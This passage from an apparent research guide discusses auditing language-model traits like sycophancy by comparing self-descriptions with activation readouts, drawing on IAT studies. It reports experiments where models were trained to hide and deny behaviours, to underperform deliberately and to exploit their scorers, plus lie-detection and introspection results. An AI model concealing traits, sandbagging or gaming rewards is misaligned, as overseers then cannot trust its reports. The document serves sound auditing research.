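In 2009 Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues combined the results of 122 studies that compared IAT scores with behaviour or other outcomes. They concluded that the IAT predicted behaviour between racial and other social groups better than self-reports did, but self-reports predicted better in seven of the nine areas, including political and consumer preferences.

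*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) challenged the conclusion about race. The earlier analysis had averaged each study's results into one number, even when a study measured very different outcomes. Oswald and colleagues instead analysed 298 separate correlations, added newer studies and corrected errors, including a result based on fabricated data. On average, the IAT correlated with discrimination at 0.14 and self-reports at 0.12. If both measures follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.14 means that a person with an above-average IAT score has about a 54 percent chance of discriminating more than average, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

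The IAT's highest correlation, 0.42, was with brain activity. That figure comes from only eight samples, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't validate one internal measure against another. The two can be correlated and still predict little about behaviour.

Self-reports predicted behaviour no better than implicit tests did, perhaps partly because the questionnaires in these studies were weak. Oswald and colleagues note that earlier reviews found correlations of about 0.25 between self-reported prejudice and behaviour. If the questionnaires were weak, an implicit test that only matches them may also be a poor predictor.

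The IAT's defenders, including Greenwald and Banaji, replied with a larger meta-analysis. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) combined 217 reports covering 36,071 participants. The standard IAT's average correlation with behaviour was only 0.10, but they argued that the average was misleading because results varied so much. The 90 percent prediction interval for the correlation in a new study ran from −0.14 to 0.32. When they accounted for measurement error, the IAT and self-reports each predicted some behaviour that the other did not.

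They also found that many of the studies were too weak to answer the question. The median sample was 40 people, which can reliably detect only correlations of 0.43 or more. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 studies that followed good practices, such as using the standard IAT, setting out to test its link with behaviour, and measuring behaviour that closely matched the test. It was 0.02 in six studies that did poorly on these criteria. This is a reasonable defence, but the groups are small, and Kurdi and colleagues identified these features in the same data, so new studies would have to confirm the difference.

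Kocielnik and colleagues questioned language models about specific behaviours instead of broad traits, and their findings are consistent with the importance of a close match between a measure and the behaviour it is meant to predict. A readout for sycophancy may similarly predict whether a model abandons a correct answer but not whether it overpraises a poem. An auditor has to check the readout against each behaviour that matters, in enough conversations to detect a modest relationship.

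### Changing the score

If the associations that the IAT measures cause discrimination, weakening them should reduce it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies (87,418 participants) that tried to change scores on the IAT or similar tests. Many procedures changed the scores, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Their effects on behaviour were trivial, and the changes in scores did not account for any changes in behaviour that did occur.

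The associations may have little influence on behaviour. Alternatively, some procedures may have changed how people performed on the test without changing the associations, as happens when researchers tell participants to fake their answers. The changes may also have been too small or brief to matter. Most of the studies used short interventions, often on students. Lai said in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* that the data could not distinguish between these explanations. Forscher said in Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior* that the research wasn't ready to inform public policy.

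Developers could make a similar mistake with a language model. If additional training lowers its malice score, the model may have become less malicious, or the training may have changed its activations so that the old direction no longer measures malice. Developers can find out which happened only by testing the model's behaviour again.

### One person or a whole group

A test can be good enough to compare groups but too unreliable to judge one person. Suppose someone scores one standard deviation above average on an IAT with a retest correlation of 0.50. If scores follow a normal distribution, that person has about a 28 percent chance of scoring below average the next time. Random errors largely cancel in the average of a large group, so the same test can show that entomologists have a weaker preference for flowers over insects than other people do.

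Classifying individuals can work when the differences are large and researchers use several tests. Lane and colleagues describe a study that combined three IATs to distinguish people with a snake phobia from people with a spider phobia, and classified 92 percent of them correctly. But few audits involve such a clear contrast.

Repeating a test also helps. If one session has a reliability of r, the average of k sessions has a reliability of

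kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so four sessions raise it from 0.50 to 2/2.5 = 0.80. With people, practice gets in the way, because those who have taken an IAT before tend to get less extreme scores. An auditor is usually in the position of judging one individual, but can start thousands of fresh conversations with the same model. Averaging over them removes random error but not a confound.

### Where the comparison breaks down

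A response time is an indirect and noisy sign of what happens in a person's mind, whereas an activation is part of the computation that produces a model's reply. An auditor with the model's weights can record activations exactly, run the same text again, and change a single word to see what changes. Researchers can't do this with people, because they can't restore a person's mental state from before a test and repeat it under slightly different conditions.

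An auditor can also change an activation directly, which is called steering, and compare the replies with and without the change. The procedures that Forscher and colleagues reviewed, such as giving people a goal or taxing their attention, affect many mental processes at once. Steering is much more precise, although it can also affect more than the intended trait. The IAT's poor record therefore doesn't mean that internal readouts will fail.

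These advantages mostly concern access and precision. They don't establish whether a direction labelled "sycophancy" measures sycophancy, and validity is also the harder problem for the IAT. Psychologists are better placed to test it, because they can check whether a score predicts behaviour across thousands of people, while studies of language models have compared a few dozen models at most.

### Word associations without the weights

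Researchers have adapted the IAT for language models. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to match each word in a list with one of them. A model shows a gender stereotype if it tends to match Ben with words like "salary" and Julia with words like "wedding". The researchers tested eight models trained to align with human values, and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

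They also had the models make decisions about people from different groups, such as which of two candidates should get a job. The word associations predicted these decisions better than an older method based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. Here a test of the model's output did better than a measure of its representations, though embeddings are not the same as persona vectors. The word task and the decisions also both involve choosing between people, so they may agree partly because of their shared format.

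This kind of test falls between a questionnaire and an internal readout. It doesn't ask the model to describe itself, and anyone who can chat with the model can run it. But it measures which words the model chooses, not how quickly it responds, so it lacks the time pressure that makes the IAT hard to fake. A model that recognises the test could give balanced answers.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that models so far often show bias even when they say they intend to avoid it. An auditor would have to test whether the associations rank models correctly on real decisions, such as screening job applications, by using those decisions.

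## What should an auditor conclude when a model's self-description and its internal readout disagree?

A disagreement shows only that at least one of the two scores is a poor guide to what the model does. For example, a model might strongly disagree with the statement "I change my answer when a user objects to it", while its activations as it replies project far along a sycophancy direction. The model may be hiding its sycophancy, but there are at least five other explanations. The best next step is to judge the replies themselves for sycophancy, which usually shows which score is wrong.

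### Six explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The self-description is a stock answer from training | The model describes AI systems in general in much the same way, and its answer stays the same when its behaviour changes |
| The readout is confounded | The high score disappears after controls for length, topic and similar features |
| The model represents the trait without having it | The score depends on whose words or character the text contains |
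| The model has the trait but holds it back | Ordinary replies look fine, but the trait appears under particular conditions |
| Reporting and acting depend on different internal processes | Steering can change the self-description without changing the behaviour, or the reverse |
| The model misreports itself | Other ways of asking produce a more accurate answer |

Several of these can be true at once. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, for example, most of the directions that changed what models said about risk did not change their choices. This can happen whether or not a readout is confounded.

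A model can easily represent a trait that it doesn't have. When Geng and colleagues ran Michael Corleone's lines from *The Godfather* through Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting profile correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings of him. The readout described Corleone well but didn't measure Qwen's own character.

### Stock self-descriptions

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know in which situations they misbehave. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers under pressure in each of many exam subjects, then asked it to predict those rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 percent for every subject. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between models' behaviour and their predictions from a short description of each situation averaged only 0.04.

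Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The predictions therefore seem to reflect something about how AI assistants behave in general, but little about how the models differ from one another. For behaviors where a high rate was harmful, the models also predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

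These correlations compare situations within one model, so they don't test whether a model that is more sycophantic than others describes itself that way. Sycophancy was also a small exception, because predictions from the exact questions contained some information that other models' behaviour did not (a partial correlation of 0.21).

If nearly every model denies being sycophantic, a denial is weak evidence that a model isn't. Suppose half of all models are sycophantic, and 90 percent of the sycophantic models and 95 percent of the others deny it. After a denial, the chance that a model is sycophantic is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or 49 percent, barely below the initial 50 percent. After an admission, it is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 67 percent.

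### When self-descriptions are right

Models sometimes describe their own behaviour correctly without any examples of it in the conversation. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to make risky choices or write insecure code could describe these habits, although the training data never described them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiments with open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). After training on risky choices, Gemma-2-9B always gave the answer that matched its training when asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A version of Qwen trained on insecure code gave answers that matched its training 82 to 85 percent of the time.

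They then kept the original weights and added a single steering vector, optimised to make the replies in the training data more probable. It produced matching self-descriptions 100 percent of the time for risk and 87 percent for code. One change can evidently alter both a model's behaviour and its self-description. However, on a test with one-word answers, a vector that only makes the word "risk" more likely would also produce a match.

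A model's ability to describe itself correctly appears to be specific to each behaviour. The vectors for risk and code were nearly perpendicular, and using one in place of the other gave matching answers only about 10 to 22 percent of the time. If a model describes one trait correctly, an auditor therefore has little reason to trust its description of another.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-descriptions still match their behaviour after it changes twice. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on correct answers or secure code. The averages below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

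| Latest training | Judged harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, including the three originals, judged and self-assessed harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is much stronger than in most questionnaire studies, probably in part because the training created such large differences.

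The corrective trivia training reduced self-assessed harmfulness by more than three-quarters, but judged harmfulness by only about 40 percent. The two scores are on different scales, since the judged score uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, much of the harmful behaviour remained even as the self-assessment improved, especially in the two smaller models. A developer who relied on the self-assessment would have overestimated how well the training had worked.

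Researchers haven't settled whether such results show that models can observe their own internal states. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. It concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. An auditor can check whether a self-description is accurate without settling this question.

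### Models trained to deny a trait

A model can have the information it needs to report a behaviour and still deny it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or deferring to users. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. Admissions then became much rarer, but the flattering models still flattered users in ordinary replies, and an AI agent acting as the auditor reliably identified the flattery just by chatting with them.

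Access to activations helped this agent less than prompting did. It identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone and in 58 percent with its best prompting tool. SAEs provided little benefit, and steering the models toward honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent. However, the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, which is harder than scoring a trait an auditor has already named.

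A model's denial that it has a behaviour can also be true. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed, so a denial from one of the other six may be accurate.

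Lie detectors could in principle show whether a model's false denial is a lie or a mistake. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), activation probes detected models' false denials of a hidden goal with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for five of eight models. The lowest AUC was 0.63, for a model trained to underperform at maths. That model may not have believed that it had the goal, since the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

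The UK AI Security Institute's results are less encouraging. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 models whose written reasoning revealed beliefs that their answers concealed. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

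Another approach is to train the model to disclose more about its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of fine-tuned models with known behaviours to train one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes such models describe what they have learned. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once. Another model, trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies, reported 16 of 52 learned behaviours with the adapter, up from 2 without it.

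But these admissions can be false. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 15.8 percent of replies from models that had not learned it, compared with 33 percent from two models that had. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that when the adapter missed a behaviour, it consistently reported wrong ones. Their own adapter made about half as many such errors, but it needs the model's fine-tuning data.

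### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

To find out whether a model is holding a trait back, an auditor might steer it and see whether the trait appears. Zeng and colleagues did this for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at increasing strengths. They sorted the traits as follows:

- **Natural:** the unsteered score is at least 70, and steering raises it by no more than 10 points.
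- **Steerable:** the unsteered score is below 70, and steering raises it by at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the unsteered score is below 70 and steering raises it by no more than 10 points, or the researchers can't build a usable direction.

The increase is an average over the layers tested, at the highest steering strength. Each cell below gives the number of natural, steerable and intractable traits, in that order.

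| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving as a clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and character | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Moving the cutoff for the unsteered score by 5 points changed no labels, but moving the cutoff for the increase by 5 points changed up to ten labels per model.

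A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the clinical traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the desirable traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were. The exception was the seventh desirable trait, a preference for open-ended exploration, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. This agreement suggests that training had made the models behave roughly as a clinician should, though the ratings reflect one person's judgement.

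Sycophancy was steerable in both models. This doesn't show that either was suppressing an urge to flatter, since a model that can merely imitate sycophancy would respond to steering the same way. Zeng and colleagues didn't steer with random directions for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b judged the replies, including its own.

A missing readout isn't evidence of a missing trait, as the "evil" trait shows. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to build a direction for it. But steering the model with the direction from a fine-tuned variant raised its average evil score to 62 at the best setting. Scores varied widely between replies, with a standard deviation of 44, and the model sometimes began to reason toward harmful content, then stopped and refused. The experiment shows that gpt-oss-20b can produce evil replies when steered, but not that it tends to produce them.

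### Readouts that follow an answer without causing it

An accurate readout may still have little to do with how a model arrives at its answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models called 41 to 89 percent of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without it. Their activations also moved toward "true" along truth directions, which normally separate true statements from false ones.

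The role seems to change the model's answers mostly through something other than the model's internal representation of truth. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the role's effect on the answers shrank by only 0 to 13 percent. A truth probe at the position where the answer begins correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the role's effect.

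Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. He tested only linear probes, so the models may also represent truth in a form that such probes miss. A role might also make a model more willing to agree with anything. *when role playing do models believe what they say* controls for this by comparing statements that a historical character would have believed with statements on the same topics that the character would not have believed. All of these statements are false today.

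The result means that an auditor's sycophancy readout could predict very well whether a model will give in to the user, but not measure what causes it to. The readout could then fail when a new prompt changes the replies through a different cause. It may also change with the persona. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, directions for the same trait differ between the personas a model adopts, and probes built on the default assistant may work less well on others.

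A model's self-description and its internal readout can also disagree without deception, because they are produced in different ways. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on why models' factual answers differ from truth probes, reports no notable cluster of cases in which a model seemed to intend to deceive. The answers and the probes were two ways of making a prediction, and combining them could improve accuracy.

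### A decision procedure

1. **Check that the scores really disagree.** Repeat the questionnaire in new conversations with different wording. Compare the projection with those of replies from the same model that judges have rated as frank or sycophantic.
2. **Judge ordinary replies.** Use a second model and several people, and keep the questionnaire out of these conversations, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that its presence can change the behaviour.
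3. **If the replies match the readout, investigate the self-description.** Ask the same questions about AI assistants in general. Fine-tune a copy of the model to behave differently and see whether its answers change. Then ask less directly, for example in which of two situations it would give in more often.
4. **If the replies match the self-description, investigate the readout.** Run the controls for confounds, change the user's tone while keeping the reply fixed, and look for conditions in which the trait appears.
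5. **Steer along the trait direction and along random ones.** If the trait direction changes the replies but not the self-description, the two probably depend on different processes. If it changes neither, the readout may still predict behaviour, but it probably doesn't measure a cause of it.

### A model that denies being sycophantic but has a high readout

Suppose a model's questionnaire score for sycophancy is 1.5 out of 5. The average projection is 2 for its frank replies, 7 for its sycophantic replies, and 6 for a new batch of ordinary replies. The new batch is (6 − 2)/(7 − 2), or 80 percent, of the way from the frank average to the sycophantic one. The auditor starts 200 new conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer.

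If the model gives in 120 times, its self-description is wrong. The self-description is a stock answer if the model also claims that AI assistants in general almost never give in, and if a copy fine-tuned to stand its ground gives in 10 percent of the time instead of 60 but still scores 1.5 on the questionnaire. If the model instead identifies the subjects on which it gives in most often, and does so more accurately than general knowledge of AI assistants would allow, it has information that its denial leaves out. That would be evidence of misreporting, but not of an intention to deceive.

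If the model never gives in across 200 conversations, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of giving in is below about 1.5 percent for conversations of the same kind. A model with a 1.5 percent rate would get through all 200 without giving in only about 5 percent of the time. The readout is then the most likely source of the disagreement, and the high score may disappear once the auditor controls for reply length or politeness.

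If the score is still high after those controls, the auditor should try conditions that the first test left out, such as distressed users, matters of opinion, long conversations and agent tasks. The prompts should look as little like a test as possible. If the model flatters only distressed users, the high score reflected a real problem that the first test missed. If a thorough search finds nothing, the auditor should report an unexplained high score, not hidden sycophancy.

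### A model that says it is sycophantic but has a low readout

An admission deserves more attention than a denial, especially if the model was recently fine-tuned, because models tend to describe themselves in flattering terms. But a model can also learn a description of a behaviour without fully learning the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their models on conversations that demonstrated a hidden behaviour and the other half on 40,000 documents that described it. The models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour more readily.

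The auditor should judge replies for several forms of sycophancy, since the direction may detect only some of them. Suppose the model sticks to its correct answers but praises poor essays. The auditor can use the direction to score its inflated and honest reviews. An AUC near 0.5 would mean the direction misses this form of sycophancy, so the auditor needs to build another direction from examples of praise. If the AUC is high, the direction does detect it, and the first batch of replies probably contained too few essay reviews to raise the average.

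If a model describes itself as sycophantic but is frank in every test, the self-description is probably wrong. Reverse-keyed items can show whether the model agrees with most statements regardless of their content. If it also describes AI assistants in general as sycophantic, it may be repeating a common criticism of chatbots from its training data.

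## Can trait scores be compared between different models?

An auditor can find out which of two models is more sycophantic by having a judge grade both models' replies on the same scale. Comparing their raw projections doesn't work, because each model's activations have their own axes, size and zero point. Several methods make projections partly comparable, and they work best for two versions of the same model.

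### Why raw projections differ

If two models use lists of numbers of different lengths for each token, an auditor can't project one model's activations onto the other's trait direction. Even when the lengths match, the projection may not measure the same trait, because each model learns its own arrangement of concepts during training. Suppose one toy model represents kindness in the first number of its list and another represents it in the second number. Projecting onto the direction (1, 0) then measures kindness in the first model but something else in the second.

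The auditor can build a separate direction in each model, but the scores will still differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary among texts with the same label, such as positive reviews. The average variance per number was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, which gives standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84. A difference of 1 along a typical axis is therefore large in Llama and negligible in Gemma.

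An obvious correction is to subtract the mean of a model's projections from each one and divide by their standard deviation. In the invented example below, projections track a judge's ratings perfectly within each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Projections of ordinary replies, average and standard deviation | 10 and 2 | 500 and 100 |
| Judged sycophancy of the same replies, average and standard deviation | 20 and 5 | 60 and 20 |
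| Projection of one new reply | 14 | 400 |
| Standardised score of the new reply | +2 | −1 |
| Judged sycophancy of the new reply | 30 | 40 |

Both scores are now in standard deviations, but model B's reply is more sycophantic and gets the lower score. Each model's own average has become zero, which hides that B is far more sycophantic than A overall. One standard deviation also represents 5 points of judged sycophancy in A and 20 in B. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average would bring back the arbitrary zero point of raw projections. Standardising can't show whether the two directions measure the same trait. If B's direction measured politeness, its standardised scores would still have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

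### The shared scale of a questionnaire

Every model can answer the same questionnaire items on the same 1-to-5 scale, but that scale is common only within one questionnaire. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) notes that established personality inventories lack a common representation for comparing constructs from different instruments.

Two models may also understand an item differently. One might agree with "I change my answer when a user objects to it" because it takes the statement to include users who offer good evidence. Psychologists look for such problems by checking whether a test has the same structure in different groups of people. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* ran a similar check on 19 behavioural traits in three models, using versions of each model that expressed different traits. Factor analysis, which looks for a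 few dimensions that explain the correlations among many scores, found three factors. The traits' weights on each factor were very similar across models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, while random data rarely exceeded 0.58.

Two of the three models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which makes the agreement less surprising. Even when models share the same structure, their score levels aren't guaranteed to be comparable, because the correlations would stay the same if one model rated itself a point lower on every item.

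### Reference replies and judge scores

An auditor can put projections from different models on a common scale by having each model play the same two characters, one frank and one flattering, and measuring where its ordinary replies fall between them. A position of 0 matches the frank character, and 1 matches the flattering one. This removes differences in units and zero points, but it assumes that the models play the characters equally strongly.

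Suppose a judge gives model A's frank and flattering characters 10 and 90, and model B's 10 and 50, because B plays the flatterer only mildly. A's ordinary replies lie at 0.5 and B's at 0.75, so B looks more sycophantic. Converting the positions back to judge scores reverses the order:

A: 10 + 0.5 × (90 − 10) = 50

B: 10 + 0.75 × (50 − 10) = 40

Ma and colleagues' method makes the same conversion, so its scores also depend on the judge. Zeng and colleagues avoided the problem when they sorted traits in two models by comparing judge scores instead of projections.

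Using a fixed set of texts removes the dependence on acting ability. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had Olmo-3-7B-Instruct read 1,652 replies that people had written to requests for advice. They standardised each reply's score using the average and standard deviation of the model's projections for these texts. A positive score means that a reply is above the human average along a given direction, and the researchers warn that it is not an absolute level of a trait. Two models could read the same texts, but their scores would be comparable only if their directions measured the same thing.

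### Comparing patterns among roles and traits

The cosine similarity between two directions in the same model has no unit, so researchers can check whether roles or traits relate to each other in the same way in different models without comparing score levels.

Lu and colleagues compared the roles behind the Assistant Axis across Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions per role, and they averaged its activations for each role. They then computed principal components, the directions along which the roles differ most. To compare a component between two models, they correlated how strongly each role pointed along it in one model with how strongly it did in the other.

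| Component | Correlation between models | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 for every pair | Characters such as bard and ghost from assistant-like roles such as reviewer and consultant |
| Second | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma | Collective from individual roles in Qwen and Llama, informal from systematic ones in Gemma |
| Third | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near 0 with Gemma | Roughly, empathetic from blunt roles in Qwen, passionate from robotic ones in Llama, and solitary from social ones in Gemma |

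All three models distinguish the assistant from other characters in much the same way. On the first component, the assistant's ordinary replies lay only 3 percent of the way in from one end of the range of roles. An auditor still shouldn't match directions between models by rank, because the third component in Gemma is almost unrelated to the third in Llama. Even the first component might not separate out the assistant in some other model, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis from the assistant's ordinary replies, as they did, instead of relying on that component.

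Different models at the same distance from the assistant persona can also behave differently. When the researchers steered the models away from that persona, Qwen often claimed to be a human with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman characters equally often.

Traits gave more consistent results across models than roles did. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, each of the first three components had a correlation of 0.70 or higher between every pair of models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) ranked the similarities among 1,036 concept directions in each of three models, and the median correlation between the models' rankings was 0.987. It built the directions from contrasting stories, so part of the agreement may come from the stories themselves. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small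 Language Models* (2026) found a common pattern among 21 emotions in five small models, and two Llama models matched most closely.

To check whether sycophancy scores can be compared between two models, an auditor can list the sycophancy direction's similarity to every other trait direction in each model, then correlate the two lists. Geng and colleagues compared one model with human ratings in this way and found a median correlation of 0.8 over 385 traits. A low correlation for sycophancy would suggest that the label means different things in the two models. A high correlation would support comparing the models' sycophancy scores, but it wouldn't show which model is more sycophantic.

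### Carrying a direction to another model

Researchers can also translate a direction from one model's activations to another's. Sadeghi and Becker ran neutral sentences through models A and B and fitted a linear map that predicts B's activations from A's:

h(B) ≈ M h(A) + b

A steering direction v is a difference between two activations, so b cancels and the direction becomes Mv in model B. A direction w for reading a trait requires the map from B back to A, h(A) ≈ N h(B) + c. Substituting this into the projection gives

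w · h(A) ≈ (Nᵀw) · h(B) + w · c

where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped. Model B's reading direction is therefore Nᵀw.

The experiment covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Reading directions transferred from another model kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance accuracy of the receiving model's own direction. For example, if the receiving model's own direction had an AUC of 0.90, a transferred direction that kept 85 percent would have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.84. Steering directions kept less of their effect than reading directions kept of their accuracy in 11 of 12 pairings, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance.

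These results show that a carried direction can rank texts within model B, but not that B's scores are on the same scale as A's. The constant w · c would in principle align the zero points, but a systematic error in the map would shift all of B's scores.

Earlier work has transferred directions between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe transferred from a model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Vectors that change the language of a reply also worked when transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding steering vectors in a small model and mapping them into a larger one.

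Transferring a direction from one model to another needs a control, because the map between them might produce an effect without matching the right concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares transferred vectors with random directions and with vectors from a map fitted to wrongly paired concepts. An auditor transferring a sycophancy direction should make the same comparisons, and also test the direction on labelled replies from the receiving model.

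### Directions across one model's training

Two versions of one model are easier to compare, because the later one starts from the earlier one's weights. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four persona vectors through 17 stages of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, when it learned to predict text. During pretraining, a model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex and had OLMo continue phrases such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet".

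Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. They may exist earlier, since the method works only after the model can write coherently. The evil vector reached its full steering effect almost immediately, while the humour vector still had little effect at the end of pretraining. The real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger than those of random directions and vectors built from shuffled labels, which did almost nothing.

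The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, but generally less strongly than later ones. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before it had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished model.

OLMo's earliest vectors may still be inaccurate for reading later versions, since their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about 0.3. The prompts used to build a vector can matter nearly as much as the stage of training. In the fully pretrained OLMo, evil vectors built from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had similarities to one another below 0.5. An auditor comparing two versions should therefore use the same prompts for both. Changing the judge that filtered the replies made little difference, with similarities of at least 0.93 for all four traits.

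Later training may change directions much less. Lu and colleagues took role-play replies generated by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B and ran them through the version without chat training. The two versions' directions for the same role had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Audits most often compare a model with a fine-tuned version of it. The auditor has to decide which version to run the replies through, and a study of advice shows how much this choice can matter. Kumar and colleagues found that chatbots reassure people who ask for advice even when a challenge or practical help would suit them better. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on those of its own replies whose approach came closest to a human adviser's.

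They then measured how far this training had moved the model along the Assistant Axis, in standard deviations:

| | Original model's replies | Fine-tuned model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reads | 0 (starting point) | −0.06 |
| Fine-tuned model reads | Not reported | 0.63 lower than when the original reads them |

The figure of −0.06 compares two sets of replies using the same reader, so it measures a change in the writing. The new replies are almost as typical of the assistant as the old ones. The figure of −0.63 compares two readers of the same replies, so it measures a change in how the model processes text. An auditor who let each version read its own replies would get the sum, about −0.69, and might wrongly conclude that the model had begun to write much less like an assistant.

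The larger shift could reflect a real change in character that these replies don't show, or a change in the model's internal coordinates. If fine-tuning lowered one number in every activation by the same amount, even for a weather report, the projection would fall without any change in character. An auditor can check for such a change by running both versions on neutral text and rebuilding the axis in the fine-tuned model. Filling the empty cell in the table would show whether the shift also occurs on the original model's replies.

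Kumar and colleagues have some evidence that the change in processing is more than a shift in coordinates. They held the text fixed and compared this change with the effect of telling the original model how comforting or challenging the human adviser had been. The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.39. For a model fine-tuned on its own ordinary replies, without guidance from the human ones, the similarity was −0.08. The researchers don't claim that the shared part causes the better advice.

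The original model does detect large changes in writing when it reads both sets of replies. Another version, trained to imitate the human replies word for word, moved 2.4 standard deviations toward impoliteness and 2.1 toward apathy. People also rated its advice as more harmful than the original's. The same approach works for two unrelated models, because a third model can read the replies of both, even if their weights are secret. The resulting score measures only what they wrote, so it is an alternative to a judge's rating and provides no information about their internal states.

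A common reader doesn't help if the direction measures the wrong thing. The training on selected replies moved the sycophancy projection by only −0.02 standard deviations, but among posts where a probe indicated that a challenge was warranted, it raised the rate of constructive challenges from 19 to 50 percent. The sycophancy direction separated replies that challenged the user from those that didn't with an AUC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The impoliteness direction, by contrast, detected contemptuous replies with an AUC of 0.98.

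The sycophancy direction may still detect flattery, since flattering someone is different from failing to challenge them. But an auditor who relied on that direction here would have missed the main effect of the training.

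## Can internal readouts flag training data that would change a model's character?

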